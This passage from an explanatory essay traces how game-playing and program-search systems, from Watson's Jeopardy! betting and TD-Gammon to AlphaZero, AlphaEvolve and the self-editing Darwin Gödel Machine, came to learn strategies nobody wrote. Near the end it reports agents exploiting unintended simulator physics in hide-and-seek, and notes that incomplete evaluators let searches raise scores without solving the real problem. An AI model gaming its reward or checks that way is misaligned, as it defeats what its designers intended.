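For each ordinary clue, the simulator used random draws to decide who tried to buzz, who got in first and who was right. It contained no actual clues or answers. The simulated average contestant tried to buzz on 61 percent of clues and was right 87 percent of the time. In a model of the ten most successful players, these figures were 85.5 and 91.5 percent. The team estimated the simulated Watson's rates by running the real system on old clues.

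The team also had to guess how people would behave against a computer. Average contestants usually bet round numbers on Daily Doubles and seldom bet more than $5,000. The team correctly expected champions to bet nearly everything against Watson, and built this into its models of stronger players.

In late 2010, Watson played 55 practice games against former champions. The simulator had predicted that Watson would win 72.4 percent of them, and Watson won 39, or 70.9 percent. With a sample of 55 games, the uncertainty is about 6 points either way, so the result could also fit a somewhat less accurate simulator. The simulator was less accurate about how often Watson would be ahead before the final clue, predicting 81 percent when the actual figure was 89 percent.

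### Putting a value on a score

The neural network estimated Watson's chance of winning from any point in a game. The engineers chose its inputs, which included the three scores, the number of clues and Daily Doubles left, and the money still on the board. It had hidden units between the inputs and the output, like the networks that learned "exactly one". Gerald Tesauro, who led the strategy work, had used a similar method in the 1990s for a program that taught itself backgammon.

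In reinforcement learning of this kind, a program plays a game and then adjusts its earlier estimates to better match what happened later. A situation that usually leads to a win gradually gets a higher estimate, without anyone having to tell the program which bet was right.

A separate model estimated whether Watson would answer the Daily Double correctly, based on how it had done on earlier clues in the category. Four right answers out of four gave 75 percent, the highest possible figure. Watson then combined the two estimates for each bet:

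chance of winning = p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is the estimated chance of winning with the new score.

Tesauro and colleagues apply this formula to an old episode in which a contestant found the last Daily Double with eight clues still to come. The contestant had $10,400, and the opponents had $11,400 and $9,400. For this example, the researchers estimated V by simulating the rest of the game many times, and they assumed a 70 percent chance of a correct answer.

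| Bet | Chance of winning if right | Chance of winning if wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 39% | 31% | 36.6% |
| $10,400 | 70% | 3% | 49.9% |

The overall figure for the larger bet is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 3, or 49.9. On these estimates, betting everything is better than betting $1,000 if the contestant is more than about 47 percent sure of answering correctly. The contestant bet $1,000, got the clue right and won the game, but a single win is poor evidence that the bet was good.

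The best bet can change sharply with Watson's confidence. In one practice game, Watson had $11,000, its opponents had $4,200 each, and it had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly. Watson's confidence was 75 percent, and the formula recommended betting about $9,300. It would have recommended the $5 minimum at 45 percent and the whole $11,000 at 85 percent, although nobody had written a rule connecting those percentages to those amounts.

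People adjust their bets much less. Narayanan and Kukavica found that contestants on a winning streak bet only $100 to $500 more, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The Jeopardy! Fan's *New Research On Daily Double Bets Quantify Bias* (2016) reports a study by Jetter and Walker of 12,596 bets. More than half were within $500 of the clue's printed value, even though that value is no guide to how much to bet and the average maximum bet was $5,914.

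### How much better the bets were

Watson's earlier betting program followed hand-written rules that tried to build a lead or catch up without letting the score drop too far. With those rules, Watson won 61 percent of simulated games. The network raised this to 64 percent when it assumed the same confidence for every Daily Double, and to 67 percent when it instead used live confidence estimates, which the old rules had ignored. Replacing the rules with the network therefore accounted for only half of the six-point gain.

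Tesauro and colleagues also compared the network's bets with the best bets they could find through long simulations. On average, Watson's chance of winning was about 0.6 percentage points lower with the network's bet than with the best one. Most of that loss came from large mistakes near the end of games, when a small change in score can matter a lot. In one game with four clues left before Final Jeopardy, for example, Watson's chance of winning peaked at a bet of about $3,000, fell for larger bets, and then rose to a higher peak near $12,000, where a correct answer would have put Watson too far ahead to be caught.

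The team fixed this by replacing the network with simulation near the end of a game. Watson played out the remaining clues many times for the possible bets and compared the results. The average loss fell to about 0.25 points, roughly half of which came from limits the team had set on risk. Some of Watson's best betting thus came from calculation during the game rather than from training the network.

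Tesauro and colleagues used more than 2,200 past episodes to estimate how much human contestants lost through their bets on the last Daily Double of a game. They first kept each contestant's right or wrong answer, replaced the bet with a computed one, and simulated the rest of the game. This gave a loss of 2.9 points per bet, which is probably too low because the computed bets did not account for how confident the contestant had felt. They then assumed that every contestant had the average chance of answering a clue in that row of the board. This gave a loss of 4.0 points, which is probably too high because it counts a small bet as a mistake even when the contestant knew nothing about the category.

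Humans bet an average of $2,870 on these clues, while the recommended average was $6,220. By betting too cautiously, players who were behind lost an estimated 4.8 to 5.5 points per bet, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 for leaders.

Watson's figure of 0.25 points covers all its Daily Doubles, so the comparison is not exact, but Tesauro and colleagues considered its late bets nearly perfect, as measured by the simulator. If the simulator's model of how opponents respond to a large bet was wrong, it would have led Watson to bet badly, and people would have been marked down for betting differently.

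### Looking for Daily Doubles

A player who answers correctly usually picks the next clue. The team simulated games to test several goals for choosing clues, including earning the most money and learning about a category. Finding the Daily Doubles mattered far more than any other goal while any remained hidden.

Watson started with the frequencies from past episodes. Besides being rare in the top row, Daily Doubles appear more often in the first column than in any other. Each time a clue turned out to be ordinary, Watson updated the remaining squares by Bayes' rule. With one Daily Double on the board, the update is

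new probability = old probability / (1 − probability of the square just opened)

If Watson opened a square that had a 20 percent chance of hiding the Daily Double and found an ordinary clue, another square's 10 percent chance rose to 12.5 percent. The second round had two Daily Doubles, which never shared a column, so Watson kept a probability for every pair of squares.

Tesauro and colleagues tested different ways of choosing squares in 500,000 simulated matches against the model of the ten best players.

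| How Watson chose squares | Share of Daily Doubles found | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| left to right, top to bottom | 32.2% | 62.1% |
| by the usual rows for Daily Doubles | 51.0% | 68.6% |
| by probabilities updated during play | 56.2% | 70.9% |
| the same, with rules for keeping control and learning about categories | 56.2% | 71.4% |

Simply searching for Daily Doubles in the rows where they usually appear accounts for 6.5 of the 9.3 points gained. The last version added a small bonus for squares where Watson was likely to keep control of the board. Once Watson had found all the Daily Doubles, it chose low-value clues in the categories where it could learn most.

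Strong opponents noticed that Watson learned from the answers in a category. In informal tests just before the televised match, two of them picked high-value clues first in the categories where Watson could learn the most. Tesauro and colleagues saw signs that the champions in the match did this too. The champions may therefore have chosen some clues to find Daily Doubles and others to disrupt Watson's learning.

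### When a guess costs nothing

For most of a game, Watson tried to buzz if its confidence in an answer was above roughly 50 percent. One reason for a low threshold is that a player who stays silent gives the others a better chance to score. Many human contestants thought Watson's threshold was too low, and some objected strongly.

Suppose a right answer adds 3.25 points to a player's chance of winning. A wrong answer takes away 3.25 points and then costs another 0.96, because the opponents can still answer. Staying silent also costs 0.96. Buzzing is then the better choice if confidence is above

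3.25 / (2 × 3.25 + 0.96) = 0.44

These are Tesauro and colleagues' estimates for an average human player facing a $1,000 clue early in the game. They kept Watson's usual threshold at 50 percent, partly because Watson was slightly overconfident at that level and partly because its wrong answers often helped opponents find the right one.

Near the end of a game, the best threshold could be very different. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last ordinary clue, which was worth $800, and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. The calculated threshold was zero, so Watson should have tried to answer however little confidence it had. This result surprised Tesauro and colleagues until they analysed the position.

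If nobody answers the clue, Watson is safe, because the second-placed player can reach only $27,000 by doubling up in Final Jeopardy. If Watson buzzes and is wrong, it still has $27,200 and is still safe. The second-placed player can overtake Watson only by answering correctly and reaching $14,300, which would double to $28,600, and this is true whether Watson guesses wrongly or says nothing. The third-placed player could at best tie with Watson, and in those games a tie for first counted as a win. But a correct guess by Watson would settle the game immediately.

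Watson calculated this threshold by working through the possible outcomes of the clue and simulating what might follow each one. The threshold did not come from training, and people had written the procedure without knowing the result.

People can make serious mistakes in such positions. In another practice game, Watson answered the last ordinary clue, worth $2,000, incorrectly and fell to $23,200. A former champion with $12,800 then buzzed, although a correct answer would not have improved the champion's prospects in Final Jeopardy. The champion was also wrong and dropped to $10,800, which was less than half of Watson's score and too little to win.

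The rule about ties produced even odder advice. A leader with exactly twice the second player's score can guarantee at least a tie by betting nothing in Final Jeopardy. The second player can then share the win by betting everything and answering correctly. In one example, a player with $5,000 found a Daily Double while the leader had $21,400, and Watson's software recommended betting $4,900.

The remaining clues were all worth multiples of $400, so half the leader's score would always be an odd number of hundreds. Winning $4,900 would give the trailing player $9,900, also an odd number of hundreds, so an exact two-to-one score would still be possible, whereas winning $5,000 would rule it out. Betting $4,900 instead of $5,000 raised the estimated chance of winning from 6.4 to 7.2 percent.

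Deliberately answering wrong can sometimes help a player. The puzzle editor Peter Gordon pointed this out to the team, and they later found more examples while testing Watson's buzzing. But the buzzing calculation they published compares only buzzing with staying silent. It includes a wrong answer only as a possible result of buzzing, so it could show that a mistake would help Watson, but Watson could not use it to choose to make one.

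### What the team decided

The team set Watson's objective, which in the practice games was to maximise its chance of finishing first. For the televised match, which combined the scores of two games, the team changed the objective to maximising the probability of finishing first plus half the probability of finishing second. They debated the half weight at length, because second place would have meant beating one of the two best human players.

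First place paid $1 million, and Tesauro (2011), in *Watson's wagering strategies*, gives the prizes for second and third as $300,000 and $200,000. Moving from third to second was therefore worth only an eighth as much as moving from third to first. Watson's objective instead counted second place as worth half as much as first, which encouraged safer bets. Watson could learn to pursue either objective, but it had no way to choose between them. Tesauro and Campbell (2016), in *Extending Game-Based AI Research into the Wild*, observe that in many practical tasks people may be unable to write down the exact objective at all.

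The team also restrained Watson's Daily Double bets, because following the formula exactly led to what Tesauro and colleagues call "a frightening amount of risk". They penalised bets with widely different outcomes and limited how much a wrong answer could reduce Watson's chance of winning. In the $11,000 example, where Watson went on to answer correctly, this cut the bet from about $9,300 to $6,700. The smaller bet lowered Watson's overall chance of winning by only 0.2 percentage points, but would have left that chance more than 10 points higher after a wrong answer than the larger bet would have.

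The network for single games was poor at estimating when Watson might build an uncatchable lead. For the second game of the televised match, the team trained a new network and added a hand-written estimate of that chance to its inputs. This appeared to remove the large errors near the end. Hidden units might in principle have learned something similar from the scores, but those in the first network had not learned it well enough.

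The overrides in Final Jeopardy show most clearly that people had final control. Watson chose its bet by sampling about 10,000 sets of likely human bets and comparing its own options against them. This sometimes recommended a small bet when Watson was leading. Suppose Watson has $20,000 and the second player has $14,000. The leader usually bets $8,001, which beats a doubled $14,000 by $1. But if Watson is wrong, it falls to $11,999, and a second player who bet $2,000 or less wins even with a wrong answer. If Watson bets $3,000 instead, it keeps at least $17,000, while a second player who bets $2,000 or less can reach only $16,000. However, Watson then loses to a second player who bets everything and is right.

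In the first series of practice games, the team made Watson place the usual bet in such cases, because they were unsure of their model of human betting and thought it would be embarrassing for Watson to answer correctly and still lose by betting too little. Watson would otherwise have made the small bet in five games, and the second player didn't make the bet it was meant to counter in any of them. In the second series, the team allowed the small bet only when Watson had unusually low confidence in the category.

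When Tesauro and colleagues replayed 2,092 past games, leaders won 67.0 percent with the usual bet and 67.9 percent when the program could also choose small bets. The difference was not quite statistically significant, so they had no strong evidence that the override was a mistake.

Some of Watson's final bets came from rules that the team took from strategy guides or worked out themselves. Tesauro gives an example in which Watson has $20,000 and its opponents have $13,000 and $7,000. The usual bet is $6,001, but the team's rule reduces it to $6,000. If Watson bets $6,001 and is wrong, it has $13,999, and the third player can beat it by doubling to $14,000. The team discovered this rule and programmed it into Watson, so Watson did not have to learn it.

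### Whether the strategy was new

If a new behaviour means a new single action, Watson's strategy software could not gain one. It could only make legal bets, open squares on the board, and buzz or not buzz. The strange bets that puzzled viewers of the televised match came from a change that people had made. In the practice games, the team had limited Watson's Daily Double bets to multiples of $100. They later made the program faster and let it consider every dollar amount.

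The reach test gives a different result for a strategy than for a single bet. A player with $11,000 who picks any multiple of $100 at random has about a 1 in 10 chance of coming within $500 of a best bet of $9,300. Getting that close ten times in a row would take about 10 billion attempts on average. An untrained network could have made one good bet by luck, but it could not practically have kept doing so over many games. Watson's old rules could not have done it either, since they gave the same bet at every level of confidence. By this test, the learned strategy was new to Watson.

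What Watson learned in simulated games also carried over to games with real clues and opponents. Watson beat champions about as often as the simulator had predicted, but its answers had improved too, so we can't tell from those results how much was due to betting. In simulation, Watson won 50 percent of games with simple strategies and 70 percent with all the advanced ones. Transfer was limited even within the quiz, because Watson needed newly trained networks for the two-game match.

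Unlike the ranking software, the network probably gained something new by the mechanism test, namely a method nobody had written for estimating the chance of winning from the scores and remaining clues. Tesauro and colleagues tested how accurate its estimates were but did not report what its hidden units responded to.

Human players already knew parts of Watson's strategy. Tesauro and colleagues cite an earlier book by a champion named Harris, who advised players to look for Daily Doubles in the bottom rows. Arthur Chu, who won several games in 2014, told Higgins in *Our Interview With Jeopardy! Champion Arthur Chu* that Chuck Forrest had dominated the show in 1985 by jumping between categories. Chu hunted for Daily Doubles himself, partly because Watson had done so. But updating exact probabilities after every clue, as Watson did, was probably beyond any human player.

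The same is true of large bets. The Conversation's *Can James Holzhauer be stopped?* points out that hunting for Daily Doubles and betting heavily on them were not new when Holzhauer became famous for them in 2019. In *How Watson Learns Superhuman Jeopardy Strategies*, Tesauro calls Watson's strategies "superhuman", which describes its calculations better than its general approach.

Ordinary contestants were slow to adopt that approach. When Holzhauer was betting nearly $9,900 on Daily Doubles, the average bet had risen by only about $200 since 2001, according to Uproxx's *‘Jeopardy!’ Champ James Holzhauer’s Daily Double Dominance Is The Evolution Of Recent Strategy*. J! Archive's *Jeopardy! Round Daily Double statistics for Season 35*, which includes some of his games, gives a second-round average of $4,148. J! Archive's *Jeopardy! Round Daily Double statistics for Jeopardy! Masters* gives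 a higher second-round average, $6,904, for that competition among the best players.

Former contestants can now check their own bets with calculations much like Watson's. Board Control's *How to Evaluate Daily Double Wagering* examines a bet its writer made on the last Daily Double of a game. The writer had $12,000 against opponents with $7,000 and $2,800, and bet $4,000 after a few seconds' thought. The calculation put the best bet for a player with average accuracy at $3,500, which would have raised the chance of winning by only 0.04 percentage points.

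## Learning from self-play and from searching over programs

Watson's betting network learned how to judge a position in the game, but IBM's engineers chose the measurements it used as inputs. Other systems have relied less on their designers' choices. Some learned a game through self-play, improving by playing against themselves, and a few search through computer programs, including their own code.

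### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's program, the one he and Wiener argued about, could choose which measurements to use, but only from a list that he had written. It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach. It assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program, and picked its own move accordingly. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), gives the score as a weighted sum:

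score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x compares the two sides on one feature of the board, such as how freely their pieces can move. Samuel supplied 38 features. The program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve.

To learn, the program scored a position, then compared that score with the one it got by looking ahead from its next turn. If the later score was higher, the position had probably been better than it looked, so the features that favoured it deserved more weight. For each feature, the program kept a running correlation C, a number between −1 and 1 that recorded how often the feature had pointed in the same direction as the later correction:

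new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

Here s is 1 if the feature and the correction had the same sign, and −1 otherwise. N starts at 16 and rises in steps to 256, so C changes more slowly as the record gets longer. If C is 0.5 and N is 16, an agreement raises C to 0.53 and a disagreement lowers it to 0.41.

The feature with the strongest correlation got the largest weight. A feature with a third of that correlation got an eighth of the weight, and a negative correlation reversed the feature's sign. After every move, the program put a mark against the feature with the weakest correlation. A feature with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list, and the feature at the front of the list replaced it.

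For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha changed its weights after every move, and Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading feature to zero, because small adjustments might never get Alpha out of a mediocre strategy.

In an early series of 28 games, the features all started with equal weights. The learning was so unstable that at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. The program played extremely badly for the first seven games, but by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. It still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

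Samuel thought it was fair to criticize the program for not inventing its own features, but wrote that nobody had yet devised a "satisfactory scheme" for this. He could not supply all the features he wanted himself, because experts seemed to use some concepts he could not define. Other features on his list had nothing to do with ordinary checkers knowledge, and he had found them more or less by accident.

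He partly overcame the limits of a weighted sum by combining features. For a pair of features A and B, he could add four more: both, A without B, B without A, and neither. Giving equal weight to "A without B" and "B without A" detects when exactly one of the two is present, which no weighted sum of A and B alone can do. His 27 simple features would have needed 1,404 such combinations, so he used only a few at a time. A person had to define each combination before the program could learn that it was useful.

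Samuel also kept the sign of the piece-advantage term fixed. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose. A second reason for the fixed term was that a program that only tries to make its earlier scores match its later ones could succeed by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has no bearing on who is winning.

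In a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the weighted sum with tables that he considered much better. The program improved greatly but still could not beat checkers masters.

### Learning backgammon from the bare board

Samuel never solved the problem of getting a program to find its own features. In the early 1990s Tesauro made progress on it with TD-Gammon, a neural network that taught itself backgammon. In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their checkers in opposite directions along a track, and landing on a single enemy checker sends it back to the start.

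TD stands for temporal difference, the gap between an estimate made now and one made a moment later. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for changing the network's weights after each move:

change in weights = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the network's estimate, from the position at move t, of how the game will end, and α is a small number that sets the step size. ∇Yₖ is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly raises the estimate for an earlier position k. The sum covers every position so far, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, weakens the correction for positions further back.

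Suppose the estimated chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 after a move, and λ is 0.5. The rule raises the estimate for the latest position, corrects the estimate for the position before it half as strongly, and corrects the one before that a quarter as strongly. After the last move, the rule uses the game's actual result in place of the next estimate. Like the piece advantage in Samuel's program, the result keeps TD-Gammon's network from settling on estimates that agree with each other but don't reflect the real chance of winning.

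In some experiments, Tesauro gave the network only the number of checkers at each place on the board. It started with random weights and chose moves for both sides. The first games were so aimless that they lasted hundreds or thousands of turns, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games, the network was hitting exposed checkers and protecting its own.

It first learned simple rules that a weighted sum can express, such as that exposed checkers are bad. Later it learned that the value of holding a point can depend on the rest of the board. For example, holding the 7 point helps a player who still has checkers to bring home but becomes a liability once the other checkers are home.

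The best of these networks had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program of Tesauro's that had learned from expert games and used hand-made features. Tesauro inspected the trained weights and found patterns much like the features an engineer might design. In terms of the mechanism test, training had produced these patterns without anyone programming them.

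Under the reach test, the whole strategy is new but a single good move is not, as with Watson's bets. A player has about 20 legal moves for an average roll. If a network chose at random among 20 moves each turn, and one was clearly best, it would choose the best one 25 times in a row about once in 3 × 10³² games.

Tesauro's learning rule may have mattered less than it seems. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a network with about 4,000 weights by simple hill-climbing, starting with every weight at zero, and still produced a competitive player. Tesauro himself attributed much of the success to the dice, which create varied positions and ensure that even random games finish. In games without chance, a program can learn a terrible strategy that works only against itself.

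### The openings that experts adopted

The raw-board network played well, but not at master level. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to its inputs, creating TD-Gammon 1.0. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* estimates that the latest version's level of play was extremely close to that of the world's best players. Against some of those players, version 1.0 lost by a total of 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 by 7 points over 38, and version 2.1 by 1 point over 40. Luck plays a large part in backgammon, so 40 games are too few to show which side was stronger.

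TD-Gammon's effect on expert play is easier to see. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This move, called "slotting", risks a hit for the chance of a strong position. The alternative, "splitting", moves one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out both moves many times, and the results favoured splitting. A few leading players tried it and did well in tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

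TD-Gammon judged the two openings by playing both sides, so errors in its play could have biased the comparison. The tournament results are independent evidence, though fashion probably contributed to the change. The version that changed people's minds also had features designed by people, so it is a better example of a program correcting expert opinion than of one learning without help.

### AlphaGo and move 37

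DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes two neural networks: a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that predicts the winner. AlphaGo first trained on thousands of expert games, so it had picked up human habits before it played against versions of itself.

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished expert commentators. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities until this move changed his mind.

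During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead, and its estimate of what a human would play steered the search towards familiar moves. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome the low probability that a human would play it. That value came partly from the value network and partly from quick simulated games played to the end.

Move 37 itself was not new by the reach test. A program that picked each move with the same probability as a human expert would have a 63 percent chance of playing move 37 at least once in 10,000 attempts at that position, but it would have no way to identify which attempt was the good one. AlphaGo had gained the ability to recognise a strong move that its human examples made look unlikely.

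Rarity alone does not distinguish the machine's play from Lee's either. Lee won the fourth game with his 78th move, to which Google gave the same odds of 1 in 10,000.

### Learning from the rules alone

AlphaGo's successors learned by self-play, without expert games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and its successor AlphaZero learned chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) too. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, given no knowledge of the games except their rules. Within 24 hours, it played all three better than any human.

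AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search uses these to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose on its own. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its estimates are closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

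For chess and shogi, this replaced a great deal of human work. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that all the strong earlier programs for these games had relied on hand-written knowledge. But people still designed AlphaZero's network and search, and gave it the rules.

*Learning to Play* also notes that although the same AlphaZero design learned three games, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Each trained network was good at only one game, and AlphaZero's general ability to learn board games came from its designers.

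### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A program might play better than people just by applying familiar ideas more accurately. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not have.

Inside the network, each position becomes a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers that separated one group of positions from another, such as those on a line of play that the search preferred and those on a line it rejected. In symbols, they looked for a vector v that satisfied

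v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for matching positions in the two groups. They preferred vectors with few non-zero entries, and treated each one as a possible concept.

Many such directions are useless, so the team applied two filters. To test whether another network could learn a concept, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also required novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did.

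Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They attempted one set, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted a new set. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but these percentages are based on few puzzles. They are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's, so a player could score better by learning to expect unusual moves.

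The filters are probably stronger evidence than the puzzles. They suggest that AlphaZero's network contained useful patterns that another network could learn and that were less present in human games. Nobody could have written these patterns into the program, because nobody had described them.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible pattern in a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers that contribute most to its strength. The deeper layers may represent chess in an unfamiliar way, or they may hold the same concepts in a form the researchers' method could not detect.

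### Hide-and-seek in a simulated world

Board games have a short, known list of legal moves. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI put learning agents in a simulated physical world, where nobody could list in advance everything the agents might do with the objects around them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes how two teams of these agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward when all of them were out of sight and lost reward when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers' reward was the opposite. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they earned no reward for doing so.

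At first the seekers chased the hiders, who ran away. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to block doorways with boxes and build shelters while the seekers waited to start. The seekers learned to push ramps against the walls and climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the game began.

The seekers then surprised the researchers by using a locked ramp to climb onto a box, riding the box across the floor to the shelter and dropping in. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was not standing on the ground. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box as well. In other versions of the game, hiders learned to force ramps out through the outer walls, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air with a ramp.

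Each team's improvement gave the other a new problem, so the difficulty rose without anyone designing harder tasks or changing the reward. Ramps, for example, had no obvious use until the hiders built walls for the seekers to climb over.

Box surfing used only actions the designers had allowed, and the simulator's code made it possible, but the designers had not intended it. The simulator's physics differed slightly from what they had in mind, and the agents learned during training to exploit the difference.

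### How AlphaEvolve searches over programs

A search over programs can change a system's structure as well as its numerical parameters, since a program may contain any steps the programming language can express. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses large language models to propose changes to the programs.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) lists what a user gives the system, including a description of the problem and a starting program, usually a naive one. The user typically also supplies the evaluator, a program that scores each attempt. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

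1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model writes a changed version.
3. The system runs the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. Programs that work and score well join the collection, from which the next prompts draw.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the selection also preserves variety, for example by keeping separate populations or good programs of different lengths. Otherwise the search could fill up with near-copies of an early success. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model providing the mutations.

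AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method for two 2×2 matrices needs 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. His method also works for 4×4 matrices if each is split into four 2×2 blocks. Using it once on the blocks and again for each product of blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Alexander Novikov and colleagues reported a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48. Anyone can check the method by writing out the algebra, without having to trust the system.

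AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by improving a working program that people had given it to search for such methods numerically. People also chose the problem, the general approach and the definition of success, but nobody told AlphaEvolve what changes to make to the program.

Supplying these can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints in their problems and finding scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If the evaluator is incomplete, a search can raise the score without solving the problem the user had in mind, as with the faulty physics in hide-and-seek.

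It is harder to say whether AlphaEvolve gains any behaviour by finding such a program. Its search changes the collection of programs but not the language model, so if the user deleted the collection, the system would have to start again. Unlike ordinary sampling from the model, however, the search builds each attempt on earlier successes. Novikov and colleagues found that results got worse when they gave the models the same starting program every time. In Li and Liu's terms, the search helped to get past a barrier.

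The method does not seem to depend on DeepMind's particular models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, though the two systems were not run side by side.

### An agent that edits its own code

Whereas AlphaEvolve improves programs that users give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves at least part of the program that makes the improvements. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs can almost never be found in practice, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests.

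The system begins with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. It picks an agent from an archive, has that agent edit its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. If the new version still works, it goes into the archive. Because the archive keeps many versions, a design that looks mediocre now can lead to a better one later.

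On SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better tools for editing files, among other changes. The gains were smaller when the researchers prevented the agents from either editing themselves or using the archive.

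The language model stayed the same throughout, so some of the improvement may be elicitation, meaning that better tools let the model use skills it already had. To find out, researchers would have to give the first agent many attempts at the tasks that only the later one solved.

People also set the process around the agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it maintained its archive of agents or chose agents from it, and it did not choose the tests.

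Newer systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, so the search can favour an agent that produces good successors over one that only scores well itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, with gains in more than one field. Such a system still needs a way to determine which changes count as improvements.

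### Whether the rules already contained the strategies

A sceptic can reply that none of these strategies was new, because the rules and the objective already contained them and training only found them. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and which positions win, so with unlimited time one could work out the best move in any position without training anything. Similarly, the simulator's code allowed box surfing before any agent had tried it.

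The premise is correct for all the games here, but people can know every rule of a game without knowing what follows from the rules. For example, they know the rules of chess but not whether White can force a win. Even when the rules already contain a solution, a system still has to find it.

This work can be enormous for games. Samuel estimated that following every path through a game of checkers would take 10²¹ centuries, even at three billion choices a second. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues used a method that needed far less computation to show that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The rules had implied that result for centuries, but no player or program had established it.

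The rules of backgammon were also the same before and after training. TD-Gammon's network followed them when its weights were random and its games went on for thousands of turns, and it still followed them when it played like a strong human, so the improvement can't have come from a change in the rules.

Like Lovelace's argument, this one would deny originality to people, since Lee's move 78 followed from the rules of Go as much as AlphaGo's move 37 did. A sceptic who accepts this and says that nobody ever creates anything in a game can no longer distinguish someone who discovers a strategy from someone who has only read the rules.

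The sceptic has a good point about limits. Saying that a system already "contained" a behaviour is more informative when its search space is small. Samuel's program could never use a feature outside his list and its combinations, so we can infer a lot about what the program could become from the list. But AlphaEvolve can write almost any program. Saying that a programming language already contained the 48-multiplication method means only that a computer can carry it out, which is true of every method a computer will ever find.

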